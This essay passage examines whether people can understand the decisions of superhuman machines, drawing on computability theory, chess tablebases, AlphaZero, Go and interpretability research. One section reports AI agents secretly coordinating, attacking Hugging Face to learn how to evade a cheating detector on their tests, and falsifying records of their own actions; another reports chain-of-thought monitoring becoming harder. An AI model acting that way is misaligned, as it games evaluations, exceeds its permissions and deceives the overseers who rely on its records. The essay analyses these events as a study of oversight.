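In the *Interview with Greg Egan*, Egan compares his old Amiga with his new iMac but makes an exception for "responding to external events in real time", which allows for Wiener's point. If a car's computer has a twentieth of a second to decide whether to brake for a pedestrian, a machine a million times slower will reach the same decision about 14 hours later. The two machines are equivalent in the theory of computation because Turing's results don't include deadlines. Most decisions do have deadlines,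 so Egan's exception matters a great deal in practice.

### Limits that apply to everyone

Some questions about programs cannot be answered by any general method, even in principle. The best known is the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will stop or run for ever.

Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. If such a program, H, existed, we could use it to write another program, D. D takes the text of any program and runs H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong in either case.

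Even very simple programs can be hard to predict. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7. A beginner can write a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first number that fails. She would understand every line, but no one knows whether the program will ever stop. Mathematicians took until 2024 to prove that 47,176,870 steps is the longest that a Turing machine with only five internal states and two symbols, started on a blank tape, can run before stopping, because some of these machines were so hard to analyse.

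In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result by proving what is now called *Rice's theorem*. If some programs have a behavior and others lack it, no general method can decide from a program's text whether it has that behavior. For example, if we had a method for detecting whether a program sells its owner's house, we could take any program P and write a new one that runs P in isolation, then sells the house if P stops. The new program sells the house exactly when P stops, so the method would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

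The theorem rules out only a single method that works for *all* programs. It doesn't imply that any particular program, such as an advanced AI, is beyond analysis, and engineers do prove facts about programs they have written with a proof in mind.

The difficulty also depends on the word "ever" and on unlimited memory. If the owner asks whether the program will sell the house before Friday, she can find out by running a copy until Friday, provided the copy receives the same information. Any real machine has limited memory, so it can be in only so many states. If it receives no new input, it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it will repeat itself forever. Running it until one of these happens would therefore settle the question. This could take impossibly long, since a machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2<sup>300</sup> possible states, but for real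 machines the obstacle is one of time, not of principle as it was for Turing's ideal machines.

A superintelligence faces the same limits, because Turing's proof doesn't depend on how clever H is. If it had to announce its forecasts to a five-year-old who always did the opposite, it would be wrong every time. Two superintelligences would have the same trouble predicting each other.

Yampolskiy uses other impossibility results to argue that humans can't understand advanced AI, but these also apply to AIs as well as humans. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he cites Arthur Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem, which grew out of the question of whether humans could understand software with full human-level intelligence. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes in his paper on unexplainability, Charlesworth describes the theorem as a limit on *self*-comprehension for any AI or natural agent, under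 a strict deductive standard. By that standard, an AI would be no more able than we are to fully comprehend minds like its own.

Yampolskiy also argues that no human can fully understand some minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and those minds have many more. But a warehouse of hard disks full of photographs may well have more possible states than a human brain, and we can understand it. We don't need a separate thought for each possible state of a thing to understand it, as with the settings of a combination lock.

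He also argues that simpler kinds of machine can't recognise some patterns that more complex ones can. For example, a machine with a fixed number of internal states can't check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long expressions, because with enough nested brackets it runs out of states to count them. People lose count too, often after about a dozen, but they can keep track with pencil and paper. The example therefore shows a limit on people without paper, which is relevant only to the weak claim.

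*Computational irreducibility*, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, is a different kind of limit. A process is irreducible if it has no shortcut, so finding its state after a million steps takes roughly a million steps of work. Wolfram's favourite examples are rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule produces each row from the one before.

In the pattern called Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If the pattern starts with one black cell, you can work out row 1,024 without computing the rows before it. It has exactly two black cells, 1,024 places to the left and right of the first. In Rule 30, a cell becomes black if either its left neighbour was black or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black, but not both. Starting from one black cell, the central cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white,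 white, and continues with no pattern that anyone has found. Many people have looked for a shortcut for Rule 30, but nobody has proved that there isn't one.

Rule 30 isn't intelligent, and we understand it completely. For any cell in any row, we can say exactly why it has the colour it does. Irreducibility prevents us from knowing the colour early, but we can still explain it. Irreducibility probably applies to human beings as well. In *Permutation City*, a set of answers to readers of his novel of the same name, Egan says it would almost certainly be impossible to compute the state of a simulated brain ten seconds ahead without computing thousands of states in between. If so, a superintelligence would also have to work through those states to know precisely what you will be thinking in ten seconds, although it might do so in much less than ten seconds.

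### A second of machine time

So speed and the number of steps make the difference. Suppose a machine performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a person traces them by hand at one a second without resting. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so she would need about 32 million years to trace one second of the machine's work. If the machine spent an hour on its decision, she would need 114 billion years, or about eight times the age of the universe.

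The figures are quite different if she has help. The table assumes that helpers can divide the steps perfectly, which overstates how much they would speed up the work, because many steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

| Who traces one second of the machine's work | Steps per second | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 32 million years |
| A million people | 1 million | 32 years |
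| Eight billion people | 8 billion | 35 hours |
| A computer | 100 billion | 2.8 hours |

Like Searle's man with the rulebook, the eight billion people doing the tracing could each complete their 125,000 or so sums without understanding any of it. Tracing is also the wrong standard. One common rough estimate for the human brain is also about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so one person tracing one operation a second might need 32 million years to cover one second of your sister's decision to make tea. Yet you know she made it because she was thirsty.

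A long computation can have a short explanation when its steps have a pattern and the listener doesn't need every detail. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time performs about a million additions, but you can explain its result briefly. Pairing the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on gives 500,000 pairs that each add up to 1,000,001, so the total is 500,000,500,000. This explanation leaves out the intermediate totals, which matter only to someone who wants to know what the program was doing at a particular step, such as step 612,000.

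If your sister makes tea because she is thirsty, her thirst doesn't explain why she chose the blue cup, and perhaps no short explanation would. A superintelligence's decisions would presumably also vary in how much of them a brief account could explain.

### What a short explanation leaves out

Yampolskiy thinks that an explanation of an advanced AI's decision can't be both accurate and comprehensible. If a neural network bases a decision on billions of factors, an exact explanation is just a copy of the network, which nobody can understand. A comprehensible explanation has to omit most of the factors, so it is inaccurate. Having another AI explain the decision doesn't help, he adds, because a second network could copy the first and still have difficulty explaining it.

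Yampolskiy supports this by comparing explanation to *lossless compression*, which makes a file shorter without losing any content. No method can shorten every file, because there are too few short files, just as there are too few short descriptions to cover most tables of 1,000 yes-or-no answers. He concludes that some decisions have no explanation that is both complete and simpler than the system that made them. An AI could make only decisions it knew how to explain, but he objects that it would then sometimes have to pass over the best one.

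The counting is correct. A shorter program that gave the same answers as a network on every input would be a compressed description of the network's behavior. If no such description exists, every shorter account must be wrong about at least one input, but it might be wrong about only one in a trillion. The argument doesn't establish how often a shorter account fails, which people relying on that account need to know. It also applies to a telephone directory, which can hardly be shortened without losing information, so being hard to compress isn't unique to superior minds.

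The dilemma also treats an incomplete explanation as an inaccurate one. Yampolskiy's example is a network that decides on loans from a hundred facts about the applicant. Suppose, for simplicity, that it adds up points and approves any total above zero. One applicant gets +5 for her income, +4 for her record of repaying debts, and −3 for the other 98 facts combined. The bank tells her, "Your income and record gave you 9 points, everything else together took away 3, and you needed more than zero." This explanation is true and she can understand it, even though it leaves out how each of the other 98 facts counted.

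It does leave something out. Perhaps her postcode took away 8 points and the other 97 facts added 5. She might want to know that, and so might a court. But she can ask about her postcode and get another short, true answer. She could keep asking and learn any particular fact about the decision without holding all of them in her head at once. Someone checking for one kind of unfairness may need only two or three answers.

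Real networks are harder to explain than this because their factors interact. A new job might count against an applicant only if she also wants a large loan, and then it's unclear how many of the lost points to attribute to each. A hundred facts make 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three, and more than 17 trillion groups of ten. Yampolskiy quotes doubts from a survey of the field about whether disentangling such structures even makes sense. According to the survey, different networks can also be about equally accurate while reaching their answers in different ways, so the details of an explanation may change from one network to the next. If most of a decision depended on the large groups, short answers about single facts would mislead, and his dilemma would be a serious problem. Researchers have to find out for each system how much its decisions do depend on those groups.

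Yampolskiy compares the superintelligence to a parent whose five-year-old asks where babies come from. The parent may say that a seed from the father meets an egg from the mother, or that a stork brings them. He calls the first an oversimplification and the second a lie, and he's right that neither mentions DNA. But the child can add to the seed explanation at ten and again at fifteen, and would have to discard the stork story. People given a simple account of a superintelligence's decision could find out whether it can be built on in the same way by asking for more detail and seeing whether the first account still holds.

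### Is "in principle" an empty phrase?

A reader of Egan's interview was unimpressed by the idea that, with unlimited time, he could follow everything the physicist Edward Witten thinks, "given that my time is quite limited". This is a fair complaint, because calling a decision understandable in principle doesn't seem to help the people it affects if understanding it would take 32 million years.

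If time is the only obstacle to understanding a superintelligent mind's decisions, it might help to slow the machine down, share out the reading, use a faster computer or look for a pattern. None of this would work if the decisions were beyond human understanding in principle. The two situations would also look different to the people trying to understand the decisions, since people who lack only time should be able to show some progress.

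Estimates of the time needed can also change very quickly. In 1873 William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, published 707 digits of pi after years of calculating by hand, with a mistake at the 528th. An ordinary laptop can now compute all 707 correctly in well under a second. The figure of 32 million years likewise applies to the slowest possible method. Showing that a decision really takes longer than a lifetime to understand would require proving that there is no quicker way, and such proofs are rare.

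The complaint is strongest for a question that would take more steps to answer, by any method, than the universe has time for. "Understandable in principle" then means only that people have the concepts they need. But the question of how a machine reached a decision it has actually made can't be like this. The machine took only as many steps as it had time for, and another machine of the same speed could retrace them in the same time. The record of those steps has a definite size, though people might still need far longer to make sense of it.

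There may be no sharp line between the two obstacles. Yampolskiy quotes Stephen Muggleton and colleagues, who suggest measuring how hard a program is to understand by how long people spend inspecting it, because time is easier to measure than comprehension. On that measure, a program that takes a week is seven times as hard as one that takes a day, and the strong claim is that some decisions would take infinitely long to understand. No experiment could observe this directly, because people would see only that some decisions had taken very long so far.

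For anyone living with such a machine, it is more urgent to know whether they will understand a decision while they can still reverse it. Wiener's factory owner understood too late to save his business, but soon enough to avoid making the same mistake with another. Wiener also feared that people would let learning machines decide whether to launch missiles, and a mistake there might leave no opportunity to try again.

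### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were not superintelligent, but people did not understand what the agents had done until well afterward.

OpenAI approved a set of cybersecurity tests on 7 July and started tens of thousands of agents on them, each of which was supposed to work alone. On 8 July some of the agents found a way to exchange messages. The attack began on 11 July and wound down over the next two days. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

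Learning why they had done it took longer. OpenAI invited three investigators, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at the company between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

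The investigators' account of the agents' motives is easy to follow. Developers had unintentionally included some tests that nobody could pass in the intended way, so agents given those tests looked for another way to get a passing score. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they wanted to know how it worked. The attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to find this out, rather than to steal the answers.

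As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were also wrong. OpenAI had not set up the check they were trying to evade, and the agents could have received full marks without the extra effort. An observer who assumed that such capable agents must have had a good reason might have spent a long time looking for it.

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, admits that she started the investigation with "a fundamentally incorrect conception" of what had happened. After reading OpenAI's first announcement, she assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one had started several others. Her mistake was about ordinary facts, such as how many agents there were and whether they had been talking, and she corrected it by looking at the evidence.

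The three investigators had six days to examine 70,000 messages and files, plus roughly 1,300 long records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. At one minute per item, a person working forty hours a week would need about 29 weeks to read the messages and files alone. If all three investigators had done nothing else for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file and no time for the long records. They gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that was itself often hard to understand. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their report as saying that doing the work by hand in the time available would have been "completely infeasible".

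One of these assistants missed a large amount of data, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The main model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have been too charitable. Wijk and colleagues believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. If they are right, people were able to understand the material but didn't have nearly enough time to go through it, as Wiener would have expected.

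The short explanation of the motives also covers 700 agents in one sentence, although they joined at different times and for somewhat different reasons. It doesn't explain how the agents came to have those motives. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to ask whether particular training runs taught agents to behave badly, and acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

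More time won't necessarily fill every gap, because some of the evidence is missing or false. Agents had left one another messages in June as well, but OpenAI erased those on 6 July when it replaced the affected system, before anyone knew how much they would matter. The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated. Wiener's "sooner or later" holds only if the evidence still exists when people study it, and a machine that wanted to stay misunderstood would have an obvious reason to destroy that evidence.

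## What have people learned from machines that outperform them?

Chess players have had decades to study machines that outplay them, and in a few small parts of the game the machines play perfectly. If people still don't understand such a machine's decisions, lack of time is unlikely to be the reason.

### Perfect play without reasons

An *endgame tablebase* is a database that gives the best move in every chess position with a particular small set of pieces. Building one takes no knowledge of strategy. Suppose White has a king and queen and Black has a king and rook. A program first marks every position in which Black is in checkmate. It then marks every position from which White can reach one of those in one move, then every position in which all of Black's moves lead to a marked one, and keeps working backwards until there is nothing new to mark. Tablebases now cover all positions with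 up to seven pieces, and some of the forced wins in them take more than 500 moves.

In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had a tablebase for queen against rook, with about four million entries, ready for a conference in Toronto. Chess masters knew that the queen wins this ending and could ordinarily prove it against human opponents. *From Chinese Room to Human Window* relates that two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to win it against the tablebase. When they wanted to know what ideas lay behind the machine's defence, the answer was always "It's in the table," according to the AI researcher Donald Michie (1985).

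The grandmaster Walter Browne also failed against Thompson's tablebase at first, but after studying the ending he tried again and won the rook on his fiftieth move, the last the rules allowed. A tablebase contains no explicit principles, but people can use it to test their own by trying a plan, seeing which replies defeat it, and revising it.

This works less well in harder endings. Chess books had taught that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops by adopting a particular formation. In 1983 a magazine published Thompson's finding that the bishops win even against this formation. John Roycroft, the magazine's editor, studied the ending at length with the tablebase and divided one long winning line into five phases. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) calls him the world's foremost endgame scholar, but when researchers tested him, he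 had only partly mastered the ending.

Michie and Hayes-Michie then studied an ending they considered even harder, queen against two bishops, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters a 71-move win from the tablebase and asked them to divide it into phases. Three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public. The report suggests that the problem's complexity had awed the grandmasters, but some may have ignored the questionnaire simply because it was long. In the 1990s the grandmaster John Nunn published three books analysing more than twenty of Thompson's endings, so at least one person could understand a good deal about them after several years of work.

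Nobody in these cases doubted that the machine's moves were right, because anyone could check them by playing on. But the experts lacked ideas that would tell them what to do in positions they hadn't seen. Yampolskiy argued that some decisions have no explanation that is both exact and shorter than the system that made them. A tablebase does have one, because the rules of chess and the instruction to work backwards from checkmate determine every entry. A player at the board can do almost nothing with that explanation, so an explanation can be short, complete and true without being the one people need.

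### Michie's human window

Michie wanted to know which ways of making a decision people can follow. He gave the answer a name, the *human window*, in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982). Van Emden and Vellino explain the idea by comparing four ways to program a computer to play queen against rook:

| How the program chooses a move | Can people see why the move is good? | Could a person carry it out? |
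|---|---|---|
| Search every line of play to the end | Yes | No, there are far too many lines |
| Divide the win into stages and search only to the end of the current stage | Yes | Yes |
| Apply rules such as "if the position has these features, play this" | Yes, if the features make sense to people | Yes |
| Look up the position in the tablebase | No | Yes |

The window contains the two middle methods, which people can both understand and carry out. The tablebase falls outside it for the same reason Searle's rulebook did. At 400 entries a page, it would fill 10,000 pages, and anyone could look up the right move without learning what the move was for.

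Michie thought researchers should find out for each task whether a human window exists, and if so build their programs inside it. Van Emden and Vellino give a reason to expect that one often exists. Searching everything takes a very fast computer, and storing everything takes a very large memory, so the program that needs the fewest computing resources usually does some of each. To do that it needs something like stages, goals and themes, which people also use to think. A program that plays the whole game of chess can't rely on storage alone, because chess has an estimated 10<sup>50</sup> positions, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth.

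This is some comfort, since a superintelligence would also have limited speed and memory. But its limits would be much looser than ours. Any phone today can store Thompson's four million entries, so there is no longer any need to economise on them. Similarly, a mind that could easily search a billion lines might divide a problem into stages each far too large for a person to think through.

Rules don't guarantee that people will understand, either. Michie's *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985) describes a program by Ross Quinlan that learned to recognise certain lost positions with a king and knight against a king and rook. From 715 examples, the program took 34 seconds to produce a decision rule made up of 84 tests, which ran five times as fast as the best program Quinlan could write himself. When he showed the rule to a chess master, it was "completely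 opaque". Presumably the program had combined the tests in whatever order sorted the examples fastest, and the combinations didn't correspond to anything a chess player would think of. The master's difficulty can't have been the rule's length, since 84 tests would fit on a few sheets of paper, or a lack of concepts for the separate tests, since they used features of the position that Quinlan had chosen.

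Michie's remedy was to make the program learn a small rule for each part of a problem instead of one large rule for the whole. A storm-forecasting program built this way had thirty rules and could display the reasons for its forecasts on demand. If this method works generally, whether people can understand a machine depends partly on how much effort its designers put into making it understandable.

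In another of Michie's examples, an expert did learn from a machine. Researchers in Illinois gave a program data on 307 soybean plants, and it worked out rules for diagnosing nineteen diseases. Those rules made one mistake on 376 new plants. The researchers also drew up rules by questioning Barry Jacobsen, a specialist in these diseases, and these were right 83% of the time. Jacobsen worked hard to improve his rules and reached 93%, then gave up and adopted the program's rules for his own reference.

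Even good decisions cause practical trouble when people can't understand them, because a supervisor who can't tell a good decision from a fault must risk either interfering needlessly or failing to step in. In the 1970s the Hoogovens steel company put a computer in control of a mill that rolls hot slabs into thin sheet, and kept its human operators on to override the computer if something went wrong. The operators couldn't understand what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to interfere when it was working better than they could, and after they learned to stand back, they failed to step in when they were needed.

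### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players didn't have and teach them to some of the world's best players.

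Inside the network, each position becomes a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a second list, which assigns a weight to each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. With weights of 1, 0 and 2, for instance, activations of 3, 5 and 1 score 5, while activations of 1, 9 and 1 score 3. For a given position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and several that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for weights that scored the preferred line higher at every step, and among these they favoured weights that ignored as many activations as possible. (For concepts that a good plan should avoid, they looked for lower scores.)

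This produces a great many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar. The researchers reduced the number in three ways:

- They used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
- They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if this helped it with new positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
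- They checked whether the activations from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce the concept better than the activations from strong human games could. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

Of every 1,000 candidates that reached the second step, about 17 survived the third.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which is close to the top of world chess. Each first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of positions, four for each concept. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's main calculations, and finally attempted new positions illustrating the same concepts. The study gives the results as percentages, and the number of positions in each stage shows how many moves they stand for:

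| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from 13 correct moves out of 52 to 24. That is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and one player improved by only a single position. No comparison group took both tests without the lesson in between. The second set of positions might have been easier, as the researchers acknowledge, or the players might have learned only that the natural move was usually wrong in this study. The scores may also understate what they learned, because in the final stage grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

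The comments are better evidence of understanding than the scores. In one position nearly any strong player would develop a bishop to e3, and the grandmaster did. AlphaZero first moved it to g5 and retreated to e3 after a black pawn advanced to h6 to attack it. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. In one important continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because of that weakness. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster explained the bishop move in his own words, calling it "clever as it provokes h6", and went on to explain what else the pawn's new position allowed. He had found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four positions illustrating this concept, but he then found two of the four in new positions.

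The lesson failed with another concept. AlphaZero would remain a pawn down in return for more space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position before the lesson, but afterwards he rejected a similar move in another because his opponent could hold on to the extra material. Schut and colleagues think people learn rules of thumb about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero doesn't share these rules because it taught itself. Most of the new concepts were unusual combinations of ideas every grandmaster knows, such as space, exchanges and the king's safety, and none of them seems as foreign to a grandmaster as an electron is to a monkey.

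Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Their results support this for the concepts they taught. But they had already discarded any candidate concept that another network couldn't readily learn from examples, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's skill depends on ideas that are hard to teach. Many of the discarded concepts may have been worthless or applied only to one position, but the method would also have removed any that were valuable and unteachable.

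### Did Go players understand or copy?

Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs since 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues looked for evidence of this learning in more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have made instead. For example, if the program's move led to a 54% chance of winning and the human's to 51%, the human's move was three percentage points worse. For this comparison, they simulated 58 billion game patterns, or about 10,000 for each real move.

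Professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and such moves now tended to be better ones. The researchers suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. This is plausible, although other things were also changing in those years, and historical records alone can't rule them out as causes.

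The study also measures quality by agreement with a program, so a player who memorised the openings a program recommends most would appear to play better without understanding them. A move that had never occurred in a human game doesn't prove understanding either, because the player could have copied it from a program. But Go games soon reach positions that nobody has studied, where memorised moves no longer help, and an opponent can get there sooner by playing something unusual. To tell copying from understanding, researchers could compare how well players do before and after the game leaves the positions they prepared.

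*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go players, found that observing an AI's reasoning process seems to improve human decisions. In Go, this mostly means seeing the moves a program considered, the continuations it predicted, and its estimate of each side's chance of winning. The program doesn't explain any of this in words, but a player can try a different move and see the result at once, as often as she likes. Berliner and Day could not do this during their games in Toronto. Much of the understanding may come from the player, with the program only correcting her guesses.

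### Reading a language model's thoughts

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can give reasons in ordinary English, which neither a tablebase nor AlphaZero can do. These may not be the reasons the model acted on, so researchers also examine what happens inside the model.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They built a tool called the *Jacobian lens*, named after a mathematical table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. According to Bownds's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the tool measures how the model's internal activations affect what it eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. If a pattern of activity generally makes a model more likely to mention bridges later, the lens labels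 the pattern "bridge", even when the model is writing about something else. The researchers call the set of patterns they can label this way the J-space.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that the J-space works like a *global workspace*. In one theory of how the brain organises conscious thought, this is the small part of the brain's activity that becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most of the rest stays automatic and inaccessible. The paper compares the automatic part to the adjustments your brain makes to your posture as you read. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the researchers found the J-space in the intermediate layers of the network. Their commentary was not wholly independent, since Anthropic was still revising its report while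 they were discussing it, partly in answer to their questions.

This resembles the superhuman mind Vinge imagined in 1998, which had an understandable top level and a great deal of intuition beneath it. If advanced AIs are built like this, researchers might learn to read the top level, but nobody has shown that a much more capable system would keep the same structure.

The lens identifies patterns by the words they lead to, so it seems best suited to finding concepts we already have words for. This limitation matters for the strong claim because if a model had an idea that no human language could express, the lens might show nothing, or only loosely related words. Schut and colleagues' method doesn't have this problem, because a grandmaster can learn a concept from examples without anyone naming it, but the method requires a game in which researchers can recognise a good move.

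Researchers can also read the *chain of thought*, the text that many models write while working through a problem before they answer. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face learned a good deal about the agents' motives from such records. This evidence is unusually convenient because it is in a language people already know, but it is useful only as long as the text reflects the reasoning that leads to the model's actions.

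That may be becoming less true. EWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's safety overview, published with the model in September 2026, describes the model's chain of thought as substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Somewhat reassuringly, OpenAI bases these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it describes keeping the chain of thought monitorable as a core goal of its research.

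Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts were concerned about OpenAI's use of *looped Transformers*, networks that pass information through the same layers several times so that more of the computation can happen before the model produces any text. They were less worried about this model than about the industry's direction. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning steps at all. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on a common industry standard.

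If that happened, the models would have become harder to understand because of how companies chose to build them. A company could make a fairly stupid model that reasons entirely in numbers, or keep a very clever one writing in English, though it would run more slowly. Quinlan's 84 tests are a smaller example of how a system's design can make it hard to understand.

### From games to other decisions

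Games are unusually good settings for learning from a machine because the rules never change, everyone knows the player's goal, and the result soon shows who was right. A grandmaster who doubts AlphaZero's bishop move to g5 can test it by playing out the position. If a superintelligence recommended closing a hospital, people might have no agreed measure of success and no way to try the decision twice. Mathematics written by AI falls in between, because a proof is either valid or not, but someone still has to check it.

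The machines in these cases also outperform people only at particular things. AlphaZero can only play board games, and today's language models surpass experts at a growing number of tasks but are not yet superintelligent. Ideas about chess are also limited to chess, whereas a superintelligence's decision might depend on physics, economics and psychology together. The fact that grandmasters learned to value a weakened pawn doesn't prove that people could learn everything behind such a decision.

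These cases may, however, understate how much people could learn from a superintelligence, because a tablebase can't answer questions and AlphaZero could show the grandmasters only lines of moves. People still learned something, even though they had to work out almost all of the reasons themselves. A superintelligence would by definition teach far better than any human, and if it wanted a pupil to understand, it could keep trying new explanations until she did.

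## Can people judge decisions whose reasoning they cannot follow?

A superintelligence that recommended closing a hospital would be making factual claims, for example that the closure will save a certain sum and that ambulances will take four minutes longer. It would also be claiming that the closure is worth it. People can sometimes check the factual claims without knowing how the machine arrived at them, and this is a separate task from judging whether the closure is worth it.

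### Checking an answer without knowing how to find it

In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas proved that the number 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 is not prime, but his proof didn't reveal its factors. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole told a meeting of the American Mathematical Society that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said later that finding these factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Anyone in the audience could confirm the answer with a few minutes of long multiplication, without knowing how Cole had found it.

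This works because the two factors are all the evidence anyone needs. Some claims don't come with such evidence. You can check a machine's claim that its delivery route through thirty towns is under 1,000 kilometres long by adding up the distances. To check a claim that no shorter route exists, you would have to rule out about 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> other round trips, and there is no obvious evidence the machine could give you that would do that.

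An *interactive proof* lets a checker test some claims of this second kind by asking questions. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson soon found a famous example involving graphs. A graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them, and two graphs count as the same if renaming the dots can turn one into the other. Four dots in a chain are not the same as one dot joined to three others, because only the second graph has a dot with three lines. Large graphs may have no such obvious difference. Thirty dots can be renamed in about 2.7 × 10<sup>32</sup> ways, so the checker can't try them all.

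Suppose a powerful prover claims that two large graphs are different. The checker can test this as follows:

1. She secretly flips a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. She renames its dots at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. She asks which graph she started with.
4. She repeats this twenty times, and rejects the claim if the prover makes a single mistake.

If the graphs really are different, the prover can compare the shuffled graph with both originals and will always be right. If he is lying and they are the same, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other. He can only guess, so he is right half the time. His chance of surviving all twenty rounds is 1/2<sup>20</sup>, or one in 1,048,576. Being a superintelligence wouldn't help him, because the answer depends on a coin he can't see. (If he could see it through a hidden camera, he could lie to her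 all day.)

At the end, the checker has excellent reason to believe that the graphs are different, and no idea what the difference is.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that a checker can do this for a very wide range of questions. *IP* is the class of yes-or-no questions on which an all-powerful prover can convince a checker who has limited time and can flip coins. *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with limited memory, however long it takes. (Both limits may grow with the length of the question, but no faster than some fixed power of it.) Shamir's result, written IP = PSPACE, is that the two classes are the same. A checker could therefore be sure who wins a position in the board game Hex, even on a huge board, without searching through the lines of play. The club player whose chess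 program announced a forced mate could in principle be convinced in a similar way, even if the full proof had more than 10 quadrillion lines.

The main trick is to turn the question into a claim about a sum. Suppose a prover claims that the values of 2*x* + *y* + *xy*, for every combination of *x* and *y* equal to 0 or 1, add up to 7. This sum has only four values (0, 2, 1 and 4), but with a hundred variables it would have 2<sup>100</sup>. So the checker asks the prover to add up the *y* part himself and send her the result as a formula in *x*. An honest prover sends 5*x* + 1, and she confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. She then picks a random number for *x*, say 10, at which the formula gives 51. The prover now has to send a formula in *y* whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 51, and he sends 11*y* + 20. She picks another random number for *y*, say 4, and gets 64. Finally, she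 puts *x* = 10 and *y* = 4 into the original expression and accepts because it also gives 64.

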